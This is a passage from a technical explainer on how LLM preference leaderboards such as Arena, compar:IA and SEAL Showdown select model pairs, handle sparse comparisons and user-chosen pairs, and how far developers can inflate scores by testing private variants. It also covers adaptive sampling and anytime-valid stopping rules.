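Arena usually gives public models equal chances of selection, but the April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions showing new and leading models more often. According to Arena, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the selection probabilities are. This is true of the three-model cycle, at least for large samples. Even if A–B is shown much more often than the other pairs, the right weights recover the tie, as long as the other pairs are not too rare.

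The word "however" is too strong, because the probability of showing a pair can be zero. If the platform never showed C against A in the cycle, the fit would put A 141 points ahead of C, even though C beats A 60% of the time. Giving the other two pairs equal weights would not change this. Arena's policy requires every battle to include at least one public model, so two unreleased models never meet. This has little effect on the public ranking, which lists only public models, but it affects comparisons between a developer's unreleased variants.

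Weighting the pairs also doesn't correct for differences in prompts. If Arena shows a new model more often in its first weeks, a disproportionate share of that model's votes will come from the unusual prompts of those weeks. The weights don't correct for who votes, either. In the earlier example, users who liked A's short answers left without voting. This would hurt A's results in all its pairs, no matter how often each pair was shown.

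Even with perfect weights, the scores depend on which models are on the list. Suppose B's developer adds a second version that behaves exactly like the first. A beats both versions 60% of the time, and C loses to both 60% of the time. With equal weights for all six pairs, A moves 17 points ahead of B and C falls 17 points behind. None of the models' answers have changed, and the scores are still unbiased for the new list.

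### When the links between models are weak

The votes form a comparison graph, in which each model is a node and a line joins two models if users have compared them. If the graph has two parts with no line between them, the votes can't be used to compare models in one part with models in the other. Adding 500 points to the rating of every model in one part would not change the predictions for any battle that took place, so the fit has no unique solution.

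Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are unique and finite only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A connected graph can fail this condition. If every model in one group has won all its battles against the other group, the best fit puts their scores infinitely far apart. The simulated arena of Sargent and colleagues starts by choosing pairs that link separate parts of the graph and moves on only when Ford's condition holds.

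Large arenas leave many pairs uncompared. In the data that Ameli and colleagues used, 129 chatbots could form 8,256 pairs, but only 3,455 of them (42%) had any votes. That is still far more than the minimum of 128 pairs that a connected graph requires. For the 58% without votes, the relative ranking of the two chatbots depends entirely on the formula and on shared opponents.

A graph can also be only weakly connected. Suppose two groups of models each have millions of votes among themselves, but the only link between the groups is 100 votes on one pair. Any comparison across the groups then has a margin of error of at least 68 points. Anything unusual about that pair also affects every such comparison. For example, if the model from the first group wins 60% of those 100 votes only because its style does unusually well against that one opponent, the whole first group gains 70 points on the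 second.

### What happens when models retire

A retired model keeps its old votes but has zero probability of being paired with models added later, so the graph never gains lines between them. Arena retires a model when, for example, it is no longer publicly available, a newer one in the same series exists, or several developers offer better models for less money.

The Cohere-led study that tracked the arena's changing mix of languages also counted 47 models that the arena's code listed as retired, and another 205 that the site had almost stopped showing without announcement. By its count, 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Weighting is difficult for models that the site has almost stopped showing, because their few new votes would need very large weights.

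The study then simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. When all the models could meet, the fit recovered the true order. When only some pairs could meet, it put four of the seven in the wrong places. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so misspecification cannot explain the errors. Either the graph had separate parts, in which case no number of votes would have helped, or too few votes linked the models, in which case more votes would have fixed the order. The simulation shows that sparse comparisons can produce a wrong ranking, but it gives little evidence of how close Arena is to that problem.

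In its reply, Arena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the ones it had retired. It now keeps a public list of them. In the same reply, Arena disputed several of the study's other findings but did not discuss the comparison graph.

Arena's graph is unlikely to split completely, because each new model is compared with many current ones, which have been compared with many of their predecessors. Long chains of comparisons are a more realistic concern. If ten links separate an early model from a recent one, and each link rests on 1,000 decisive votes, the margin of error for comparing the two is about 68 points. Real generations of models overlap much more than that, which reduces the random error. But each link also depends on the prompts and voters of its period, and in an earlier simulation from the same study, retiring one model while the prompts changed was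 enough to reorder the others.

The study recommended retiring the lowest-scoring 30% within each group of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. That would treat the groups more evenly, but it would not guarantee that old and new models overlap. A more direct remedy is to keep a few older models in regular battles as fixed reference points, or to bring some back occasionally, as LMSYS did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. This is easiest with open-weight models, which a platform can run indefinitely. It can bring back a proprietary model only if the developer still offers it.

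## What if users or developers influence which models are compared?

In a standard battle, the platform draws both models at random, so every model gets the same mix of users and prompts, apart from chance. When users pick a model themselves, the mix varies between models. Someone who picks a model known for programming will probably ask it about programming, and may already think it is good. The model's results then depend on its users as well as its answers, a problem statisticians call confounding.

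Developers can enter several versions of a model and release only the one that voters liked best, although they can't choose their models' opponents.

### When users choose the models

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each beats a third model, C, on 70% of coding prompts and 45% of other prompts. Users decide whether to compare A or B with C, and programmers mostly choose A.

| | A against C | B against C |
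|---|---|---|
| Share of coding prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Win rate on coding prompts | 70% | 70% |
| Win rate on other prompts | 45% | 45% |
| Overall win rate | 65% | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry fit would put A 108 points ahead of B. If the pairs had been chosen at random, both models would have been compared with C on the same mix of prompts, and their scores would have been equal.

A platform that labels its prompts could remove this error by comparing A and B on coding prompts alone. It is harder to correct for things the platform doesn't record, such as how demanding each user is or how much they like a particular company. Reweighting the pairs doesn't solve this either, because the platform would need to know how likely each user was to choose each pair. Arena avoids the problem by leaving side-by-side votes out of its public ranking.

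### Battles inside direct chats

In Arena's direct chats, the user picks the model. Arena turns 10% of these chats into battles and draws both models at random, so the user's chosen model may not take part. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat, according to a help page from Arena (2026).

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles in direct chats, and it planned to add those it had collected since March. Its FAQ still says that direct mode has no voting. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they also change the mix of prompts. Battles in direct chats include the earlier conversation, and they contain more long queries, hard prompts, coding and instruction following.

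Because of the random draw, no model gets easier users than its rivals, but the new mix of prompts changes the average that the ranking estimates. In the earlier example, model A was better at coding and led model B by about 10 points when 26% of prompts were about coding. If half of all votes came from direct chats, and 40% of those were on coding prompts, A's lead would grow to about 23 points.

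These votes also have the two biases mentioned earlier, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organization as the earlier replies. The correction terms, which Arena uses in its text, vision, search and document rankings, are called `is_direct_battle` and `same_org_indicator`. One way to write the corrected model is

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_L - \xi_R + \alpha D + \gamma(O_L - O_R))}}$$

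Here $D$ is 1 for a battle in a direct chat and 0 otherwise. $O_L$ is 1 if the left model comes from the same organization as the earlier replies, and $O_R$ is defined the same way for the right model. The fit estimates $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together with the models' strengths. LMArena's ranking code uses the same kind of extension to adjust for answer style.

The bias towards the left does little harm as long as every model appears on the left half the time. If the left answer wins 53% of battles between equal models, being on the left is worth 21 points, but each model has this advantage as often as its opponents do.

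The advantage for the same organization doesn't cancel out in this way, because users start more chats with some companies' models than with others. If the advantage is worth 20 points and users start 40% of direct chats with one company's models, that company would gain roughly 8 points on average in these battles. A company with 5% of direct chats would gain about 1 point. Without the correction, popularity in direct chats would raise a company's scores.

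The advantage could arise, for example, because users picked the first model for its company's style, or because a model continues more smoothly from text that resembles its own. The single term $\gamma$ removes the average advantage whatever the cause, but $\gamma$ is the same for every organization. If one company's users are especially loyal, its models will keep part of their advantage.

### compar:IA: users may pick both models

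The French government has its own arena, compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that by February 2026 it had more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Users don't need an account, but otherwise a comparison works much like a standard battle on Arena, with the models' names hidden until the user gives feedback.

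Users of Compar IA can let the platform choose the models or pick both themselves by switching to manual selection in the model menu, according to Cnam's user guide, *Compar IA* (2025). *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that 72% of decisive French votes in the July 2026 data release came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users had picked. A mode that pairs a large model with a small one produced 8%, and a mode for small models produced 2%.

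Hiding the models' names gives less protection when the user has picked the pair. In a random battle, the answers could come from any of about a hundred models. A user who has picked the two models only has to work out which is which, and a familiar style of formatting may be enough to tell them apart.

According to compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, the official ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model to all votes and reactions from blind comparisons. By that description, it includes the pairs that users picked. By default, the ranking also adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. On July 27, 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. But it doesn't correct for differences between the people who pick each model.

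Zilinskas and colleagues repeated their style analysis using only the 98,306 battles between randomly paired models. In the analysis of formatting alone, a typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning, compared with 19% in the full data. The estimate for varied vocabulary also barely changed, but the estimate for length fell from 8% to 5%. These results are a useful check on what voters like, but they don't show whether the user-picked pairs change the models' ranking.

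Even a moderate bias could matter, because many models have similar scores. If picked pairs overstated a model's strength by 30 points and made up 19% of its votes, its overall score would be about 6 points too high. In June 2026, only 11 points separated 10th place from 20th on the official ranking.

The simplest test would be to rank the models using random pairs alone and compare the result with the official ranking. If every model lost 28% of its votes, the error margins would grow by about 18%, a fairly small loss of precision for removing the problem. A finer correction would be difficult because compar:IA collects no information about users' age, profession or education. The July release also has no user identifiers, so researchers can't check whether some people repeatedly pick the same favourite.

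### SEAL Showdown and the user's current model

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown also collects votes during ordinary conversations. *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application in which registered users talk freely with language models. According to Scale AI, the application occasionally asks users to compare two answers side by side, and they can skip the comparison or opt out of voting altogether. Scale Labs' *Methodology* explains that the comparison is blind and that the ranking uses an Elo-based rating, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

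This is a more natural setting than a website where people go to test chatbots. But a rating that adjusts for a model's opponents may not account for differences between users, and much depends on how the platform picks the two models. It could draw both at random, as Arena does in direct chats, or keep the model the user is already talking to and draw only a challenger.

Keeping the current model in the comparison would test whether users would be happier if they switched. But the current model might have an advantage, because the user chose it and is used to its style. If model A is always the current model and wins 55% of battles against an equally good model B, which is always the challenger, A will appear to lead by 35 rating points.

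An added term, like the ones Arena uses, could correct this only if models appear in both roles. If A is always the current model and B always the challenger, a 35-point advantage for the current model would produce the same votes as a real 35-point lead for A. This would be a particular problem for a new model that few people have chosen yet. Drawing both models at random avoids it, because every model can then appear after a conversation with its own company's model or another company's.

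### Private variants and unequal exposure

The most detailed criticism of developers' influence on Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Cohere. It draws on about 2 million battles from several sources, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the battles came from public records. To find unreleased models, Singh and colleagues also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity.

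They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the smaller startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Cohere had four, which it had entered for the study's own experiments. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the counts are approximate.

Arena didn't dispute these counts in its reply, but it denied favouritism. It said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site could handle, that larger companies entered more because they built more, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Access may therefore have been unequal in practice,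 even if it was equal in principle, because a developer could read the old rules without realizing that they allowed several variants.

The study also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. The highest share of battles that any one of a company's models reached in a single day was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

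The two accounts are compatible, because a rule that favours leading models will also favour the companies that make them. The exact peaks are less reliable than the general pattern. If the team's 5,800 battles were spread evenly over three months, there would be only about 65 a day. Daily figures from such small samples are noisy, and the highest of them will usually be too high.

More battles also give a developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimated the following shares of all data on the site:

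| Group | Share of data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 61.4% |
| Open-weight models | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% by its own statistics, not the 8.8% that it said the study claimed. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as "open". In the study's table, open-weight and fully open-source models together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

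How a company hosts its model also affects how much Arena data it can get. A company that runs the model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. A developer that relied on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving its models, or use what Arena published. Entering more variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

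This data could help a developer prepare for future votes, especially as some prompts recur. In the training experiment described earlier, training on such data more than doubled a small model's win rate on arena prompts. Arena correctly objected that this test used a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. It still makes some gain plausible, because the prompts came from Arena's users.

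### A live test with identical models

In March 2025, Cohere entered the same version of its model Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues presented this as a minimum estimate of what a developer could gain by entering several variants and keeping the best score.

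Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of different performance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which gives a margin of about 30 points for the difference between them. The 17-point gap is well within that margin.

Both sides are right about this test. Arena's method did not treat identical models differently, but a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The test included only one pair of entries, so it gives a poor estimate of that benefit. With margins of error like these, the higher score from two identical entries would be about 6 points too high on average.

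Cohere also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so Arena's voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The gain from choosing it would have been partly real improvement and partly luck.

### How much luck the best of many variants has

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 decisive votes per variant. Some scores will be too high and others too low. The chance that all ten are too low is less than one in a thousand, so the highest is almost certainly too high. On average,

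$$E[\text{best score}] = \text{true score} + c_N \times \text{SE}$$

where $c_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is about 1.54, so the best variant looks about 15 points better than it is. The benefit of each further variant soon becomes small:

| Equal variants | $c_N$ | Average luck of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
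| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, because under the formula above, the first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27.

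Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily and that it had nothing to do with the real site. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives a similar result. With 3,000 decisive votes per variant, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. An effect of this size can change the order of neighbouring models, but it couldn't lift a mediocre model to the top.

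Real variants usually differ in quality, which makes the possible gain larger but also means that more of it reflects real differences. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score again has a standard error of 10. The highest measured score will be about 34 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 27 come from choosing a variant that voters prefer. This supports Arena's argument that large gains have to come from better models, if "better" means preferred by Arena's voters.

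New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, because new voters have no reason to favour the variant that was lucky before. In the example of ten equal variants, 2,000 new votes on the chosen one would reduce the average error from 15 points to about 6, and 10,000 would reduce it to less than 2. Arena could also remove the error at once by discarding the votes the developer used to choose the variant. It has set aside earlier votes before, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

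### Llama 4: tuning is not luck

In April 2025, Arena users were voting on a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta had customized this version for human preference, and it differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and said it would change its rules.

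More votes on the experimental version would not have solved this problem. If voters like a model's style, new voters with the same tastes will probably like it too. Suppose a tuned variant scores 55 points above the publicly available version, with 15 points from luck and 40 from changes that voters like. Many more votes will remove the 15 points due to luck, but the variant will still lead by 40. The platform has to test the public version to find out how good it is.

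Tuning a model to voters' tastes isn't necessarily cheating, since people outside the arena may also benefit if it makes answers clearer. But tuning that only makes answers more cheerful or elaborate may help the model win battles while annoying people who use it for work. The simpler problem with Llama 4 was that people couldn't download the model that had received the votes.

### The current rules for unreleased models

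Arena's current policy still lets developers test several variants privately, as far as its systems can handle them. Each variant stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Besides the results, developers get conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models may take part in up to 80%.

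If a developer releases a model that Arena tested anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. This rule dates from September 2025. It is broader than the one in Arena's reply to the study, which would have applied only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, but it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough. The reply set the threshold at 2,000.

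The rules are stricter when a developer wants a public score before the official release. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. This addresses the problem with Llama 4, but Arena can't inspect a proprietary model directly, so it partly depends on developers to tell the truth.

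Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score secret. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar rule for private variants, under which Arena would permanently publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena has adopted neither proposal, so someone who sees a preliminary score can't tell whether the developer chose that model from two variants or from fifty.

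## How does a platform choose the next pair, and how many votes does that save?

Small leads take many votes to confirm. Suppose users cast $n$ decisive votes between two models of nearly equal strength. The 95% interval for the difference between their scores then extends

$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points either way, where $p$ is the stronger model's chance of winning and is close to one half. This margin equals a lead of $g$ points when $n = (681/g)^2$:

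| Lead in Arena scores | Stronger model's win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |

Even with that many votes, the platform would confirm a real lead only about half the time, because random error makes the observed lead too small as often as too large. Confirming it 80% of the time takes about twice as many votes, or 9,500 for a 10-point lead. At 116,000 votes per pair, the 82 million votes that Arena had collected by June 2026 would cover only about 700 pairs of models.

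A platform doesn't have to measure each pair separately, because the Bradley–Terry model also uses results against shared opponents. If $K$ models are about equally strong and the platform shows all pairs equally often, $N$ votes in total give any two models the same margin of error as $N/(K-1)$ direct votes between them would. With 50 models, about 227,000 votes give every pair a margin of error of 10 points, with only 186 direct votes per pair. Reaching that margin for all 1,225 pairs with direct votes alone would take 5.7 million.

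Ordering one particular pair, though, takes far fewer votes if users compare those two models directly. About 4,600 votes between the top two models give as much information about their order as 227,000 votes spread over all 50. The best way to choose pairs therefore depends on what the platform wants to find out.

### The 2024 rule

Early on, Chatbot Arena favoured pairs of models with similar performance, because their results were the most uncertain. Chiang and colleagues then developed a rule that gives each pair a weight equal to the amount by which one more vote would shrink its standard error:

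$$P(\text{pair } a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{v_a}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far, and $v_a$ is the estimated variance of a single vote. In the simple version that Sargent and colleagues simulated, $v_a = p(1-p)$, so $\sqrt{v_a}$ is 0.5 for an even pair and 0.3 when one model wins 90% of the time.

| Pair | Votes so far | Reduction in standard error | Relative weight |
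|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 | 0.5 × (0.1000 − 0.0995) | 1 |
| Even | 25 | 0.5 × (0.2000 − 0.1961) | 7.8 |
| 90–10 | 100 | 0.3 × (0.1000 − 0.0995) | 0.6 |

A pair with a quarter as many votes as another gets about eight times the weight, while a 90–10 split rather than an even one reduces the weight by only 40%. The rule therefore mostly evens out the number of votes per pair. Since the weight is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{v_a}/n_a^{3/2}$, the vote counts become roughly proportional to $v_a^{1/5}$ in the long run. A 90–10 pair then gets about 82% as many votes as an even one, and a 99–1 pair gets about half as many.

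To measure the savings, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and used those scores to simulate new votes.

| What the platform estimates | Random pairs | 2024 rule | Votes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

A precision of 0.3 corresponds to about 52 points on Arena's scale, which is too coarse to separate neighbouring models today. But the rule also beat random selection at every other precision tested.

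The rule saves many more votes on win rates than on scores because it is designed to improve the win-rate estimates. If the platform estimates each pair's win rate separately, it can use only that pair's votes, which may be few. A model's score uses all its battles, so the choice of opponents matters less. The site was getting 1,000–2,000 votes a day at the time, so the rule saved one to two and a half days of voting on win rates and less than a day on scores.

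### Goals that conflict

Besides precise scores, a platform usually wants frequent comparisons between its top models and quick results for new ones. Suppose it has 50 models and gets 10,000 votes a day. If it shows all pairs equally often, the top two models are compared about eight times a day, and a new model gets 400 votes a day, so collecting 1,000 takes two and a half days.

The platform could put the new model in half of all battles, which would give it 1,000 votes in about five hours. But battles among the other 49 models would fall from 9,600 a day to 5,000. Using every vote to compare the top two models instead would settle a 10-point lead in half a day, but the other models would get no votes during that time.

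Users would rather see good answers, but if every model were equally likely to be chosen, 64% of battles would include no model from the top ten. Tripling the weight of each top-ten model would cut that share to 33%. Favoring top models makes sense for a site that depends on people coming back, but pairs of weaker models would then appear about half as often, which slows the ranking of cheap models that many developers may want to use.

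Some models also cost far more to run than others. Sargent and colleagues took four models with prices of $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens in September 2026. A platform that always chose the cheapest pair would learn nothing about the other two models, so they combined a preferred policy with a minimum probability for every pair:

$$\pi(a) = \pi_{\min} + (1 - m\,\pi_{\min})\,\rho(a)$$

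where $m$ is the number of pairs and $\rho(a)$ is the probability under the preferred policy. The four models form six pairs. If all six are equally likely, and both models in each battle write the same amount, the average price is $21.62 for a million tokens from each side. With a minimum of 2%, the cheapest pair gets 90% of the battles and the average price falls to $2.80. Each of the other pairs then gets only about an eighth as many votes as before, so its win rate is almost three times as uncertain. Uneven probabilities like these also make it necessary to weight the votes.

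### How Arena's policy changed

By 2025, Arena was showing the best models more often to please users. Under the policy Arena published in April 2026, models typically have equal chances of being shown, but new and leading models have higher chances. The policy does not mention the 2024 rule or state how large the increases are.

Unreleased models may also take up most of the battles. In the example with 50 public models, the guaranteed 20% is 2,000 of the 10,000 daily votes, or fewer than two votes per pair. The other 8,000 could help rank the public models only by comparing them with the same unreleased models.

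Arena also lowered the number of votes it requires before listing a model. Models tested before release used to need 2,000 votes, and the minimum is now 1,000. Against well-established opponents, this change widens the margin of error from about 15 points to about 22.

Moving away from the 2024 rule probably made the scores only slightly less precise. Collecting 5% more votes would make up for the loss, and Arena reported a meaningful increase in daily votes when it began counting battles in direct chats.

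### Placing new models and matching similar ones

Inclusion Arena is a leaderboard that collects votes inside AI apps instead of on a website for comparing chatbots. In *Inclusion Arena*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) describe a system with two apps and more than 49 models. The apps start battles at random during ordinary conversations, and by July 2025 they had produced 501,003 usable comparisons.

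A new model begins with placement matches, which use binary search to find its approximate rank. It first meets the model in the middle of the ranking. If it does better, it next meets the model in the middle of the upper half, and otherwise the one in the middle of the lower half. Each round halves the range of possible ranks, so six rounds are enough to place a model among 49 others.

If each round used 100 votes, placement would take 600 votes. The result would be only a starting point, because an early error can put a model in the wrong part of the ranking. A model that is 50 points better than its first opponent still has about a 6% chance of losing most of their 100 battles. Later votes can correct the error, since a misplaced model will win or lose more often than its score predicts.

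After placement, the platform uses proximity sampling, which draws opponents from a band of models with similar scores. It also gives more weight to models with few comparisons. It matches similar models because a vote gives the most information about the difference between two scores when the result is hard to predict. That information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one model beats the other. The product is 0.25 for equal models, 0.23 for models 100 points apart and 0.08 for models 400 points apart. A vote between equal models therefore gives three times as much information as a vote across a 400-point gap, but less than 10% more than a vote across a 100-point gap.

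A very narrow band would be a mistake because errors add up along the ranking. Suppose 49 models of almost equal strength have 48,000 votes between them. If each model meets only its neighbours in the ranking, each of the 48 neighbouring pairs gets 1,000 votes. The margin of error is then about 22 points for the difference between neighbours, but about 150 points for the difference between the first model and the last. If the platform shows all pairs equally often instead, the margin is about 22 points for every pair, including neighbours. Proximity sampling therefore saves votes only by avoiding one-sided battles, and the band should be wide enough to include every opponent that gives the model a reasonable contest.

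### Aiming at one question

A platform that is only trying to find the best model can stop collecting votes on models that clearly aren't the best. Sargent and colleagues tested this in their simulated arena of ten models. After each battle, their targeted policy recalculated the range of possible ranks for every model. In 90% of battles, it then chose at random among the pairs that included at least one model that had been neither confirmed as the best nor ruled out. In the other 10%, it chose among all pairs.

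Suppose only two candidates for first place remain. Seventeen of the 45 pairs include at least one of them, and under the targeted policy each candidate takes part in about half of all battles, compared with a fifth under uniform sampling.

After 10,000 battles, the targeted policy, without an LLM judge, certified the best model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for uniform sampling. Certification required evidence that the best model ranked first and that none of the other nine did. With 200 trials of each policy, the 14-point improvement has a margin of error of about 10 points if the trials are treated as independent, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. Because the number of votes was fixed, the experiment shows how much more often the platform certifies the best model, not how many votes it saves.

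Buyers may not agree on what "best" means. One may need a model for code and another a model for creative writing. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, look for the models on the Pareto frontier instead of a single winner. A model is on this frontier unless some other model is better on every objective, such as code, mathematics and instruction following. Their algorithm, VB-EGE, works in phases:

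1. For each remaining model and each objective, collect battles against opponents drawn at random from the full list.
2. Calculate the model's share of wins on each objective.
3. Remove every model whose status is clear, whether it is on the frontier or off it.
4. Repeat with the remaining models, raising the number of battles for each to about four times the previous total.

Removed models still serve as opponents so that win rates stay comparable across phases. Otherwise, the remaining models would face stronger opponents as the weak ones left.

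The researchers tested VB-EGE on recorded votes from three arenas, for text, search and images, with 8 to 35 models and five to nine objectives. They treated the frontier calculated from all the recorded votes as correct. Every method found it in all 100 trials on each dataset, but the other methods needed more comparisons:

| Method | Comparisons needed, relative to VB-EGE |
|---|---|
| The same method without removing models | 4–17 times |
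| Uniform sampling of pairs, Bradley–Terry scores | 1.2–18 times |
| Uniform sampling of pairs, win rates | 15–301 times |

The two uniform methods chose pairs the same way and differed only in how they analyzed the votes. Much of the largest saving therefore comes from better analysis, not a better choice of pairs. In one set of simulations, all the weaker models were equally hard to rule out, and removing models early saved almost nothing. Adaptive allocation helps most when some models are much easier to classify than others.

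With 35 models and five objectives, the third phase requires about 1,500 battles per model and objective. If the algorithm hasn't removed any models by then, the total is about 263,000 battles, but the text dataset had only 73,135 usable records. The experiment could continue because it drew the same recorded votes repeatedly.

VB-EGE chooses the objective as well as the model, so a live arena would also have to wait for a user to send a suitable prompt. If 7% of prompts are about mathematics, the arena gets about one mathematics battle for every 14 prompts.

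### Stopping when a leader appears

In the targeted experiment, Sargent and colleagues checked the results after every battle, but only to choose the next pair. They fixed the total at 10,000 battles in advance and judged the ranking once, at the end. A platform that stops as soon as one model pulls ahead can't rely on the same intervals.

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the platform calculates it once, at a time chosen beforehand. Each additional check raises the chance that at least one interval will miss. If two models are equally good and the platform checks their scores after each of ten equal batches of votes, the chance that at least one interval wrongly shows a leader is about 19%. If the platform keeps checking indefinitely, an interval will eventually show a false leader.

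Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a benchmark with six equally accurate models to measure the effect of checking results repeatedly. They checked the results 200 times, using rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5%. In 30–51% of runs, at least one check produced a false statement about the ranking.

Stopping early also exaggerates the winner's lead. After 1,000 votes between two similar models, the interval excludes a tie only if the observed lead is at least 22 points. If the true lead is 10 points, a platform that stops at that point because it has found a winner will publish a lead more than twice the true one.

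This matters for Arena's policy of collecting votes until a new model's rating "stabilizes". If Arena judges stability by watching the scores, the results affect when it publishes the rating, and the first published interval may be too narrow. The damage is limited because Arena keeps collecting votes after it lists a model. A company that ends a private test on the first day its new model looks better has no later votes to correct the error.

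Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present SERPANT, a method that remains valid however often someone checks the results and lets the platform choose pairs based on earlier votes, in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*. SERPANT tests each pair of models with an e-process, which Khosravi and Huo explain as the wealth of an imaginary gambler.

For battles between A and B, a simple version works as follows. The gambler starts with $1 and, before every battle, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of their current wealth on A at even odds. If $x_t$ is 1 when A wins and −1 when it loses, the wealth after battle $t$ is

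$$W_t = W_{t-1}(1 + \lambda x_t)$$

If A is no better than B, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The platform can therefore declare A better as soon as the wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false claim over the whole test.

Suppose A wins 60% of the time and the gambler bets 20% of their wealth on each vote. Their wealth grows by about 2% per vote and typically reaches $20 after about 150 votes. With a single look at the results, about 100 votes would give a margin of error equal to A's lead, so being free to look at any time takes more votes. The gambler may also choose a bad stake, because nobody knows A's true win rate in advance. Khosravi and Huo reduce this risk by averaging the wealth of several gamblers who bet different fractions.

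A leaderboard tests many pairs at once, which makes a false claim more likely. According to Khosravi and Huo, Gu and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among all the tests. Fifty models require 2,450 tests, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" count separately. The gambler's wealth must then reach $49,000 instead of $20. Since wealth grows exponentially, this takes only 3.6 times as many votes, or about 540 in the example.

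SERPANT reduces the number of votes by choosing pairs as in a tournament, using past results to concentrate on the models that are hardest to separate, and by stopping when the evidence is strong enough. It can also identify only the top few models instead of ranking them all. Once it has shown that A is better than B and B is better than C, it infers that A is better than C without testing that pair. That inference would be wrong in the three-model cycle described earlier, where C usually beats A.

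Khosravi and Huo's method gets more information from the same evidence by testing whole orderings of the models instead of separate pairs. But it requires every model still in the test to answer the same questions, so an arena can't use it.

Anytime-valid methods protect against random variation in the votes, but not against changes in what users ask.

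## Can the best model be found efficiently when the prompts cannot be chosen?

The algorithms of Zhou and colleagues need an evaluator who chooses what to test. In an arena, the search for the best model proceeds like this:

1. A user sends a prompt $x_t$.
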